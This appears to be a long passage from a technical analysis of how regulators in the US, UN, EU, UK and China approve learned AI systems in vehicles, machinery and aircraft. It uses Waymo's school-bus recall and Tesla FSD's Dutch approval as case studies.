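A recall of Waymo's fleet shows how an update can undermine a safety argument. In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals and remain stopped. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October 2025. It cited media reports as the reason in its notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

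Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had features to avoid holding up priority vehicles such as buses. In mid-September 2025, Waymo broadly deployed software that predicted other road users' intentions in a new way. With the new predictions, the software sometimes determined that a car stopped for a school bus was in the way, and the car drove on. The older features had been harmless until the predictions changed, so an impact assessment that looked only at the accuracy of the new predictions could easily have missed the problem.

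Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. A safety committee approved a fix on 30 October, and all 3,067 affected vehicles had it by 17 November, eight weeks after the first case. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. It noted that the sensors for detecting and avoiding people kept working while the cars passed the buses. A guardrail against collisions would have had nothing to trigger it, because nobody was in the car's path yet.

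In December 2025 Waymo said it believed its fixes were sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The Austin school district had counted 19 incidents. Five of them came after a 5 November letter in which Waymo gave assurances about its updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Since the rollout lasted until 17 November, some of the cars in those five incidents may not yet have had the fix.

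An incident on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the NTSB's preliminary account, describes how a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a bus and asked a remote agent whether it was a school bus with active signals. The agent, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. The recall had changed how the car weighed staying stopped against clearing the way, but that change doesn't protect against a wrong answer from a person.

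On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a second inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026), into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA says most of the incidents it had identified took place after the fix. This doesn't show that the fix failed, because the period after it was much longer than the two months before it, and the count isn't adjusted for how often the cars met school buses. Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026), which is encouraging, though police don't witness every violation.

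It is not publicly known whether Waymo revised its safety case. The recall filing describes only the software change and the decisions that led to it. In December 2025, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) sought information on tests, metrics, design changes and the role of remote assistance. None of its 12 numbered requests mentions a safety case, although its request for all related assessments might cover one.

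Besides recording the fix, a proper revision would need a subclaim that the car stays stopped whatever its other goals are, supported by tests that the company repeats whenever it changes the prediction software. It would also need evidence about how often remote agents give wrong answers and what the car does when its sensor data conflicts with those answers.

The author would also have to reconsider the acceptance criterion. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The comparison might favor Waymo, since five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January had human drivers, but it doesn't justify leaving a known defect in every car of a fleet, especially one the company can correct within weeks.

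Waymo has since recalled its software for other reasons. In May 2026 it reported that cars on faster roads might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop, and it had only an interim remedy at the time, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), from July, concerns cars that could drive at speed into freeway construction zones. Waymo said the cars failed to recognise the zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The second cause resembles the school bus defect, in which one goal also overrode a more important one. If Waymo had responded to the school bus recall with a general subclaim about conflicting goals, its testers would have had a reason to look for such conflicts on freeways too.

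## Obtaining approval for road vehicles

An assessor's acceptance of the full safety case does not by itself give a car maker the right to sell the car. Vehicle law determines which cars may use public roads, and standards such as ISO 26262 are voluntary until a law, a regulator or a contract relies on them. An important difference between countries is when someone outside the company must examine the evidence.

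### Checking before sale or afterwards

In the EU, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. According to RDW, the Dutch approval authority, manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks them once they are in use. If the regulator, NHTSA, finds a safety defect, it can order a recall.

American federal standards mostly cover equipment such as brakes, lights and manual controls. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* describes a review of how 81 of them apply to new designs, particularly automated vehicles. No federal standard specifies how well an automated system must drive. A company can therefore use a foundation model to drive a car without first giving the federal government any evidence about the model, although some states, such as California, require permits. Defects then come to light on public roads,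 as they did when Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses. Type approval avoids this problem only if the authority can judge the model in advance, even though nobody has fully specified its behaviour.

Two UN agreements accommodate the two systems. Under the 1958 Agreement, countries approve vehicles against common regulations and recognise each other's approvals. Under the 1998 Agreement, which the United States and China have joined, countries write technical texts that each can put into its own law.

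### The UN rules on automated driving systems

On 24 June 2026, WP.29, the UN's forum for vehicle rules, adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles (The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026)). The rules have a separate text for each agreement, UN Regulation No. 185 for type approval and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 for the 1998 Agreement.

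The United Nations (2026) notified governments of Regulation 185 on 30 July 2026, and it will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties object. The global regulation does not itself approve any vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each party is expected to start a process for adopting some or all of it, and to explain in writing if it finds it cannot.

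Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told WP.29 in March that the rules rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the manufacturer's safety management system, safety case and monitoring. The statement appears in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, part of a website that tracks UN vehicle rules. The elements ask different things of a learned model:

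| Element | What the manufacturer provides | What this means for a learned model | Subject of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Audited processes covering the vehicle's whole life | A controlled process for developing and updating it | The company |
| Safety case | A structured argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk | Evidence that the model and any guardrail drive safely together | The complete driving system |
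| Tests | Results from simulation, tracks and public roads | Acceptable behaviour in the chosen scenarios | The vehicle |
| Monitoring and reporting | Data on performance and incidents after release | Evidence that its behaviour stays acceptable | The fleet |
| Data storage | A recorder for automated driving | A record of what the car did, but not of why the model chose it | The individual vehicle |

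None of these elements depends on splitting the driving software into units with their own requirements. A manufacturer can include evidence about parts, and probably should for the processors and the guardrail, but the main claim is about how the complete system drives.

The standard of comparison is a competent and careful human driver. A proposal for the official guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would require manufacturers to explain how they define such a driver and apply the definition. For example, a careful driver slows down beside a parked van that might hide a child. The manufacturer would have to show that its car also slows down, but not which part of the network causes this.

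The authority still has to decide how to check such a claim, and Regulation 185 does not always specify how. In September 2026 the UK listed requirements in the regulation without matching assessment provisions, as well as assessment provisions that correspond to no requirement. The guidance should fill some of these gaps. The responsible working party submitted it to WP.29 in November, and adoption is planned for March 2027, so the regulation will probably be in force for about two months before its official guidance is adopted.

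### What the UN rules leave open for end-to-end models

In October 2026 Japan asked the drafting group to consider end-to-end systems specifically. In its paper, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan acknowledges that these systems respond flexibly to traffic and depend less on expensive maps. It is concerned that outsiders can't see how the model reaches a decision, that engineers may be unable to reproduce a failure, and that accident investigators may not find the cause. Japan proposes to identify the issues and discuss whether end-to-end systems need separate requirements before amending the text. The group working on the second phase has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals, and until then authorities will have to apply general wording to these systems.

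In a paper, the UK and its approval authority, VCA, have raised the possibility of approving a driving system as a separate technical unit, much as authorities already approve tyres and lamps. This would suit a supplier like Wayve, because one audit could serve several vehicles. But they also warn that requirements may be hard to split between supplier and car maker, that the supplier might withhold information, and that legal responsibility could become unclear. A learned driving system may also behave differently when its cameras sit lower or the car brakes more slowly, so validating it in actual vehicles, as they suggest, is essential.

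The Netherlands has proposed an "AI management system", a set of audited processes for data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring. One stated advantage is that authorities would not need to re-approve updated models. This would help a company that retrains every few weeks, but auditing the process doesn't show that a vehicle running the updated model still brakes for cyclists. Another UN paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs describes a retrained model as a new version that needs to be verified, validated and assessed again. The two positions are compatible if the manufacturer repeats the tests under an audited process, but the authority would then be relying on the manufacturer's tests for every version after the first.

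Monitoring can catch some of what this misses, without access to the weights. The European Commission told the group about research on simple indicators, using a data set with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. When one crash was compared with one stretch of normal driving, the gap to the vehicle ahead correctly identified the crash about 88% of the time, and the time to collision did so about 83% of the time. Because crashes are so rare, most situations that such an indicator flags will still be harmless, so it is more useful for detecting a trend across a fleet than for judging a single manoeuvre.

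The second-phase work list also includes remote assistance and priority vehicles. Both played a part in Waymo's trouble with school buses.

### Driver assistance under UN Regulation 171

Regulation 171 covers systems that steer, brake and accelerate while a human driver remains responsible. It has been in force since 22 September 2024. The text published by UNECE, the UN commission that hosts WP.29, includes system validation, monitoring in operation and an annex on audits. According to the European Union, the regulation's technical requirements apply in the EU only if the manufacturer fits such a system.

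As with automated driving, the evidence concerns the vehicle and the manufacturer's processes, so an end-to-end model is eligible. The main difference is that the driver is the fallback, so the model is allowed to make mistakes that would be unacceptable in a driverless car, provided drivers notice and correct them in time. The authority therefore has to judge both how well the model drives and how well people supervise it, and people may pay less attention as the model improves.

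### EU rules for fully automated vehicles

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) introduced the EU's own rules for driverless vehicles. They rely heavily on traffic scenarios and limit each type of vehicle to 1,500 registrations a year in the EU.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (European Commission, 2026), a revision that took effect in March 2026, made it possible to lift the limit for automated valet parking. The car may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with people who cross its path. The manufacturer declares the smallest road user the system can detect, and testers place an object of that size behind a curve, at the bottom of a ramp and in other awkward spots. The approval authority sets the pass/fail criteria and can require more scenarios.

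These requirements concern only what the car does, so a learned model can meet them even if it cannot be divided into parts. They may also encourage developers to add a conventional guardrail that limits the car's speed wherever someone might step into the road.

One revised clause requires the manufacturer to make arrangements with every organisation involved in developing the driving system, including suppliers where relevant, so that safety management covers their work too. This gives the manufacturer a reason to demand information about how a supplier trained its model, but a supplier whose main business is general-purpose models may still refuse.

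Authorities have needed help with the regulation. The European Commission (2025) began drafting an interpretation of the regulation's most innovative parts in 2022 and published it in 2024. It then added guidance on safety management, remote management and the tests that authorities carry out themselves.

### Vehicles under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 mostly does not apply directly to cars. Instead, it adds a clause to *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), the legal basis for the EU's rules on driverless vehicles. The clause requires the Commission to take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems when it writes technical rules for AI that serves as a safety component. These requirements include data governance, documentation, human oversight and robustness.

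The phrase "take into account" leaves the Commission a lot of discretion. If it copied the data requirements into vehicle rules, car makers would need evidence about the training data as well as the vehicle, and buyers of a foundation model usually lack evidence about its training data. If the Commission decided that the existing safety case covers training data, little would change.

### Britain, the United States and China

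Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds an authorisation step for self-driving vehicles. The government must write a statement of safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and improving British road safety overall. A company, not the person in the driving seat, is responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives itself. The Act also creates inspectors who investigate incidents to find causes rather than assign blame. These provisions do not require a particular software design, but the comparison with human drivers is hard to turn into a test. As of June 2025, the government planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

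In the United States, federal law doesn't yet require a company to have a safety case approved. In January 2025 NHTSA proposed a voluntary programme, AV STEP, under which companies would submit independent assessments of their safety processes. In July 2026 it invited comments on new voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, safety management and remote assistance. It plans to accept comments until July 2027. NHTSA has also streamlined its crash reporting requirements for automated and driver-assistance systems. On 3 June 2026 it published 14 final rules deleting obsolete text from its safety standards, according to the law firm Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026).

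China is making detailed rules mandatory. Its industry ministry says national standards for Level 3 and Level 4 systems will build on the global regulation, adding more specific technical requirements and user training (Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026)). 王 (2026), in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet*, reported in June that the standard had been drafted and was awaiting approval. It includes standardised test scenarios, which make manufacturers easier to compare but also let them train for those scenarios. For driver assistance, the ministry published a separate draft mandatory standard in September 2025, with vehicle tests and requirements for monitoring the driver's attention.

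### Tesla's approval in the Netherlands

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is the end-to-end system whose European approval has been most closely watched. Tesla has described its city driving software as an end-to-end neural network since version 12. FSD is legally a driver assistance system, so the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over.

In November 2025 RDW said it expected Tesla to demonstrate compliance in February 2026. It granted approval on 10 April. The documents covered more than 400 requirements under Regulation 171 and Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law (Electrek, 2026). Article 39 lets a member state approve technology not yet covered by harmonised rules (heise's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands*). The manufacturer must show that the technology is at least as safe as the existing rules require. Such an approval is provisional and at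 first applies only in the country that grants it.

According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, the authority spent more than 3,000 hours on its own tests, which included more than 1,000 test runs. It also compared data from 1.8 million km of driving with FSD in Europe to data from the newest Teslas without FSD. This is stricter than a comparison with the average car, because the newest Teslas also have modern crash-avoidance systems. RDW's own experts also reviewed Tesla's statistics.

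However, 1.8 million km is too short a distance for a convincing comparison of injury crashes. At the American rates that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about two reported crashes and one reported injury over that distance. The case must therefore rest largely on other evidence, such as track tests and less serious events. Tesla's summary, *Article 39*, includes "surrogate" measures of safety alongside collision rates, and it acknowledges a limit on how well the fleet studies control for differences in driving conditions.

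The approval requires the car to monitor the driver's eyes and whether the driver's hands are available, and to temporarily disable FSD if the driver is repeatedly inattentive. Tesla also has to report to RDW monthly instead of annually.

When the system was approved, drivers could let the car exceed the detected speed limit by up to 50%. The Swedish Transport Administration objected in a letter of 30 April, according to Claims Journal (2026). On 3 November, RDW announced that it had approved changes requested by Tesla, including a reduction of the margin to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). On a 50 km/h street, this lowers the maximum speed allowed from 75 km/h to 55. The change doesn't require anyone to understand the network, and it shortens the stopping distance from 37 metres to 21, with the braking and reaction time assumed earlier.

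In its explanation, which followed a parliamentary debate on 16 June, RDW counted nearly 40,000 Teslas equipped with FSD that had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". At the same American rates, human drivers would have about 11 reported injuries and 0.16 deaths over that distance. The record is therefore encouraging if "relevant" includes every injury, but it provides almost no evidence about deaths. RDW does not define "relevant" or say how much of the distance was driven with FSD switched on. Since drivers can intervene, the figures also describe the driver and the software together.

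At the time of approval, RDW publicly described FSD as safer than other driver assistance systems. In its later explanation, it claimed only that FSD is "at least as safe".

By June, four other EU countries had followed the Netherlands: Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark and Belgium. EU-wide approval needs the support of 15 of the 27 member states, which must together have at least 65% of the population (Just Auto). Germany's transport minister backed approval in October (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*). Italy's endorsement in November brought the number of supporting states to 12, according to *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* (Prior, 2026). The committee then postponed its meeting to 15 December (Reuters, 2026, *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech*), when it may vote on the system, now called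 Tesla Assisted Driving (ETSC, 2026, *Q&A*).

### What the critics object to

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, is the most persistent critic of the approval. It argues that no public evidence supports RDW's claim that correct use of FSD makes roads safer, and that independent research has found no benefit from this kind of assistance beyond that of the crash-avoidance technology EU law already requires. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) also criticises a process in which a committee meets in private to extend one country's approval to the whole EU.

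ETSC has cited a Reuters report of 15 June that Tesla presented misleading safety data to European regulators. RDW says that it did not rely on Tesla's data alone and that it checked how Tesla had collected them. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute. RDW keeps much of the material confidential as commercially sensitive, and Tesla asked for the safety file to stay sealed, according to Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*. The public knows how much testing took place, but not how many tests FSD failed or what result would have led RDW to refuse approval.

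Some authorities have their own concerns. Finland's transport agency, Traficom, cited overtaking on winding two-way roads and driving at higher speeds on slippery surfaces (Just Auto). These concerns are reasonable because a learned model's record on Dutch roads is weak evidence of how it will drive in a Finnish winter.

### Fixed tests or audited arguments

Different laboratories can repeat fixed tests, an authority needs only moderate expertise to run them, and a manufacturer knows in advance what it has to achieve. They work fairly well for a narrow function like emergency braking, but cover too little for a model that drives everywhere. Even if all of RDW's roughly 1,000 runs had gone perfectly and had been a random sample of difficult situations, they would show only that the failure rate is below about three in 1,000. A manufacturer can also train its model on scenarios it knows will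 be in the test.

An audited safety case can cover hazards that are on no list, and it doesn't require a model whose inner workings engineers can analyse. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the UN rules emphasise this approach rather than a single performance limit. François Guichard, the secretary of the UN working party, believes the rules break a decade-long deadlock over automated driving (Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026)). But the motoring federation FIA regards them as the start of an evolving framework rather than definitive validation of the technology (FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026)).

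The drawback is that approval now depends much more on the judgement of the people who read the argument. An auditor has to notice that staged encounters took place only in summer, or that a guardrail shares its cameras with the model. RDW issues about 50,000 type approvals a year and spent more than 18 months on this one. Smaller authorities may struggle to do the same, especially if several manufacturers apply at once.

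Mutual recognition makes weak audits more serious, because a manufacturer can choose where to apply. When Switzerland asked whether the competence requirements in Regulation 185 also bind authorities that accept another country's approval, the UK replied that they bind only the authority that grants it (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)). This avoids duplicate work, but one weak audit can then put the same flawed model on the roads of many countries. The Commission has proposed harmonising the audits of safety management systems and requiring a recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. Both would help, as would publishing the acceptance criteria and the number of failed tests, which would let other authorities and outside researchers check an approval without seeing the model's weights or the manufacturer's source code.

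## Obtaining approval for machinery, robots, aircraft and railways

For most machines sold in the EU, the manufacturer checks the machine against the law, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. Unlike cars, these machines don't need an authority's approval. For certain riskier products, a notified body (an independent organisation appointed by a government) must examine the evidence before the manufacturer signs the declaration. A company that puts a foundation model in a robot therefore needs to know whether its robot is one of those products.

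### Which learned components need an outside assessor

The rules change on 20 January 2027, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006. According to the European Parliament, outside assessment will be compulsory for six categories. Four contain conventional products, such as lifts for servicing vehicles. The other two concern machine learning:

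- safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions
- machinery with such a system built in, if nobody has placed the system on the market separately

Both categories cover only systems that ensure safety functions. If the warehouse robot's model detects people and triggers the protective stop, it may fall under one of them. If a laser scanner triggers the stop and the model only drives the robot, neither category applies, even if the model is unpredictable. The manufacturer can then sell the robot based on its own declaration, unless the robot is on the list for another reason.

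This makes sense if the scanner covers every serious hazard, but less so for a robot that might put a plastic bowl on a hot stove. No separate device protects against that hazard, and no outside assessor has to examine the model that controls the robot's actions. The manufacturer must still include the hazard in its own risk assessment.

A machine already certified under the old directive keeps its certificate until it expires. But if the new AI requirements apply to the machine, the manufacturer may need a supplementary certificate for them, according to the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026).

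### Whether a frozen model is "self-evolving"

Suppose a company trains a person detector, freezes its weights and installs it in a forklift. Lawyers and engineers can reasonably disagree about whether the detector's behaviour is "self-evolving", because the detector learned it in training but will not learn anything more.

The testing company Intertek (2025) argues that the system's capability matters, rather than when it learned. It acknowledges that most machine-learning systems have fixed parameters once they are in use, but concludes that most components based on machine learning will probably be covered, because a trained model is complex and hard to predict whether or not it continues to learn. The article, which Cristal Standards (2025) also carries, is not an official interpretation, and testing companies earn money from assessments.

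The wording gives some support to the opposite view. Annex III of the regulation, as quoted by IBF Solutions, which sells risk assessment software, requires manufacturers to consider hazards that are foreseeable at the time of sale "as an intended evolution of its fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic". That suggests behaviour that changes after the sale. The two categories also contain the words "using machine learning approaches", so "self-evolving" would add nothing if it applied to every trained model.

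However, the narrow reading would leave the categories almost empty. TR 5469 allows a model to learn in service only if it cannot affect a safety function, so a manufacturer that follows it would never build a safety component that keeps learning. None of the learned detectors that companies install would need compulsory assessment. The broad reading therefore fits the purpose better, although the narrow one is closer to the wording.

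The European Commission's guide to the regulation might help. One of the five groups drafting it deals with AI, but in April 2026 the guide was unfinished, and the Commission confirmed that it would not be binding. Until the question is settled, manufacturers are safer treating a frozen detector as covered. An unnecessary assessment takes time and money, but a missing one could mean that every machine already sold was on the market unlawfully.

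Updates make the boundary harder to draw. A detector that engineers retrain once a year and test before release hardly evolves by itself. But if the forklifts upload images every night and an automatic process sends back new weights, the fleet's behaviour evolves without anybody deciding how, even though the weights in each forklift are frozen between updates.

### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

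The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the makers of high-risk systems, and it originally applied them directly to machinery. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to the part of the Act that already covered cars, where most of the duties do not apply directly. The stated reason was that the Act and the Machinery Regulation might overlap.

| Date | What applies |
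|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus enters into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the old directive |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as lifts, and the latest date for equivalent requirements in the Machinery Regulation |

The Commission has to write the equivalent requirements itself, in delegated acts that amend the Machinery Regulation. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, these must provide a level of protection consistent with the Act. They must also reflect its requirements for high-risk systems, including data governance, logging, human oversight and robustness, and its rules on quality management, monitoring after sale and incident reports. The Commission has less freedom here than with cars, where it need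 only take such requirements into account. Because the requirements cover data governance, a company that puts a bought-in foundation model in a safety component will probably need evidence about the model's training data.

Ståhl and Romani (2026) object to this arrangement in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*. They imagine a forklift whose AI-controlled emergency brake does not recognise a worker stepping out from behind a stack of boxes, and no record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. They argue that machinery will be in limbo for two years, and that standards cannot create protections the law does not guarantee.

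The duties for lifts and other regulated products also start in August 2028, so the delay has little to do with the special treatment of machinery. Those duties start automatically, while the duties for machinery depend on the Commission completing a delegated act. Parliament and the Council have two months to object to the act and can extend this by two more, so the Commission should submit it by the beginning of April 2028 to be sure of meeting the deadline. If the act is late, the forklift's maker may have no legal duty to keep the record that Ståhl and Romani want.

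In the meantime, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act to show that their AI meets the Machinery Regulation's requirements. The EU listed the first of these, EN 18286:2026, on 14 October 2026, according to IBF Solutions. It covers quality management, so it can help show that the forklift's maker has a controlled process for collecting data and handling complaints, but it doesn't set a limit on how often the forklift may fail to brake for a person.

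### Two meanings of "safety component"

The new requirements will cover only AI that the Act classifies as high-risk. The Act's definition of a safety component is broader than the Machinery Regulation's categories for machine learning. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a component qualifies if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce a risk, or if its failure may endanger people. A camera system that stops a robot when somebody enters its cell meets the first condition. A system that aims a crop sprayer meets the second, because it could overlook somebody standing in the field.

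The warehouse robot's driving model would probably qualify in the second way, even though a scanner stops the robot. An engineer would have to argue that the scanner prevents every dangerous consequence of a failure, the same claim an assessor needs for usage level D in TR 5469.

A safety component is high-risk only if the law also requires third-party assessment of the product. In its draft, the Commission treats this condition as met even if the manufacturer can avoid a notified body by following harmonised standards, which are European standards officially listed by the EU. For machinery, this brings in a second list of products, Part B of Annex I, where manufacturers have that choice. The same driving model could therefore be high-risk in a machine on either list but not in an unlisted machine, even if it is equally dangerous in both.

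The Commission wrote the draft before the Omnibus, but the Omnibus kept both halves of the definition. Ståhl and Romani fear that a later revision will narrow the definition and exclude systems such as AI-supported braking. A machine can also be high-risk under the Act for another reason, for example because its software monitors employees' performance, and the Act's duties then apply directly.

### Which standards a manufacturer can rely on

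A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard can presume that its machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This presumption is valuable to robot makers, but it is about to lapse. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) added the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, to the list of harmonised standards under the old machinery directive on 7 September 2026. The same decision repeals that entire list on 20 January 2027.

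The Commission therefore has to list the standards again under the new regulation. By April 2026, reviewers had compared about 670 of them with the new requirements. The Commission planned to attach restrictions where a standard doesn't cover a new subject such as AI. A robot's emergency stop might then be presumed to comply, but not its learned person detector. In August, EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reported that no harmonised standard on AI was yet available under the regulation, whose safety requirements will apply regardless. Until one is available, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and also consider the state of science and technology, to limit their liability.

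The revision of ISO 12100, the basic standard for assessing the risks of machines, is also late, so manufacturers still have the 2010 edition. IBF Solutions' *ISO 12100 Revision* (2026) reports that the first draft failed the European vote and the second failed both the European and international votes. A third draft appeared in summer 2026, and Germany accepted comments on it until 14 September, according to DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026).

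The new draft offers little help with learned models. Its main addition, shown in the foreword reproduced by Certifico, is a reference to "self-evolving behaviour of applied artificial intelligence" in the list of machine states that engineers must consider. IBF Solutions' *EN ISO 12100 is being revised* adds that the draft also mentions AI in its scope and among the limits on a machine's use, and refers readers to a separate technical report. An engineer reading the draft would know to ask whether a robot might behave in unintended ways, but not how to estimate the probability.

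The draft revision of EN ISO 12100 uses the term "tolerable risk", but CEN-CENELEC's *Revision of EN ISO 12100 ‘Safety of Machinery’ Reaches Critical Stage* reports that the Machinery Regulation does not recognise the term and refers to "residual risk" instead. French officials worry that a manufacturer could declare a risk tolerable and skip part of the risk reduction that the law requires. This dispute matters for learned models. Suppose a company shows that its model causes fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. It might stop there if the risk only had to be tolerable, but under the Regulation's approach an inspector could still ask why the company didn't also fit a guard or lower the robot's speed.

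### Robots, and humanoids that fall when they stop

ISO 10218 has one part for the robot and another for its application, which includes the tool, the workpiece and the surrounding cell. The standard's safety functions, such as protective stops and speed limits, apply whether a fixed program or a learned model chooses the movements. The standard therefore fits a design with a conventional guardrail around the model, but it does not give an assessor a method for judging the model's choices.

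The second part is harder to apply to a foundation model. A robot arm holding a sponge and the same arm holding a knife are different applications with different hazards. The integrator who installs a conventional robot knows which tool it will hold. If a robot controlled by a foundation model can pick up whatever a worker asks for, the integrator has to restrict the available objects or assess the most hazardous one within reach.

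Most guardrails for robots work by stopping the robot, because a robot arm is in a safe state once its motors lose power and its brakes hold it still. A humanoid has to keep correcting its balance, so cutting its power can make it fall. If a rigid pole 1.7 metres tall tips over, its top hits the ground at about 7 m/s (25 km/h). A 60 kg robot whose joints go limp would crumple and land more slowly, but it could still badly injure someone beside it.

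The guardrail's fallback therefore has to be a controller that makes the robot kneel or sit down, rather than a switch. The sensors, computer, battery and leg motors have to keep working until the robot has done so. As in a Simplex architecture, the guardrail must also reject any command that would put the robot in a position from which this controller could not recover, such as leaning far over a table with a heavy box.

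Failures that are harmless in a fixed arm can become dangerous in a humanoid robot. Suppose a fault cuts power to the motors once in 10,000 hours. A fixed arm would stop, but a humanoid would fall. If somebody is within reach 1% of the time, it would fall towards an occupied area about once in a million hours. That rate uses up the whole SIL 2 allowance for dangerous failures, leaving none for the model's mistakes.

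The guardrail also has to act earlier. If the robot takes two seconds to kneel, a person approaching at 1.6 m/s covers 3.2 metres in that time. The robot could reach 1.7 metres if it fell, so the guardrail must detect the person almost 5 metres away to keep them out of range. A fixed arm that stops in half a second needs only 0.8 metres beyond its reach.

Different emergencies also need different kinds of stop. Somebody standing next to the robot is safer if it keeps its balance, but somebody whose hand is caught in its elbow needs the joint to release immediately. The guardrail has to distinguish the two cases or give people separate controls for them. If the balance controller is a learned model, it performs a safety function at usage level A1 and needs its own assurance, even if the robot's other model has a conventional guardrail around it.

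ISO is drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability, meaning robots that would fall if their control systems stopped. It addresses balance, so an assessor will probably still need other guidance to judge how a foundation model chooses its actions. Until the standard is finished, the easiest arrangement to defend is a humanoid that works where nobody can come within falling distance, but this removes much of the reason for giving a robot a human shape. Another solution is a wheeled base that stays upright without power.

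### Aircraft and learning assurance

An aircraft in flight can't reach a safe state by stopping, so the recovery functions in run-time assurance have to keep it flying. EU law leaves aviation authorities largely in charge of AI in aircraft. To seven articles of the EU's civil aviation law, the Digital Omnibus added a paragraph that requires the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules for AI safety components. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 describes this as a technical correction that doesn't interfere with the existing authorities and approval procedures.

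The main authority, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), bases its guidance on machine learning on learning assurance, which replaces tracing each requirement to a line of code. The applicant gathers evidence about each step of development, from collecting the data and training the model to checking that the version on the aircraft's computer behaves like the one in the laboratory. In 2025 EASA proposed to turn this approach into specifications that applicants can use to show compliance.

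That evidence includes an operational design domain for the model, which is more detailed than the aircraft's. Suppose a model finds the runway in camera images during landing. The aircraft's domain might be "daytime landings at paved runways". The model's domain would also include the range of distances and approach angles, the height of the sun, the runway's width and markings, and the sharpness of the image. Engineers then check whether the training and test data cover these ranges and their combinations, such as a low sun over a wet runway. During flight, a monitor can warn the pilots when a value is outside its range.

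EASA's 2024 guidance covered supervised and unsupervised learning, but not reinforcement learning or models that keep learning in service. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been writing a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, which also concerns models that developers train before approval and then freeze. It was still a draft in 2025.

In aviation, freezing a model makes it eligible for learning assurance, whereas under the narrow reading of the Machinery Regulation it would exempt a safety component from compulsory outside assessment. Aviation's approach is easier to justify, because freezing a model makes it possible to test the version that will be in service but doesn't show that this version is safe.

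A foundation model can meet the condition about freezing, but the rest of the process is much harder to apply to it. A company that built a runway detector on such a model could define the domain and document the fine-tuning images, but usually could not document the pretraining data. The 2024 guidance also would not have covered a robot or aircraft model refined by reinforcement learning. For a model that answers pilots' open-ended questions, even listing the domain's parameters is hard, because no measured quantity describes the range of questions a pilot might ask.

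### Railways and AI as a development tool

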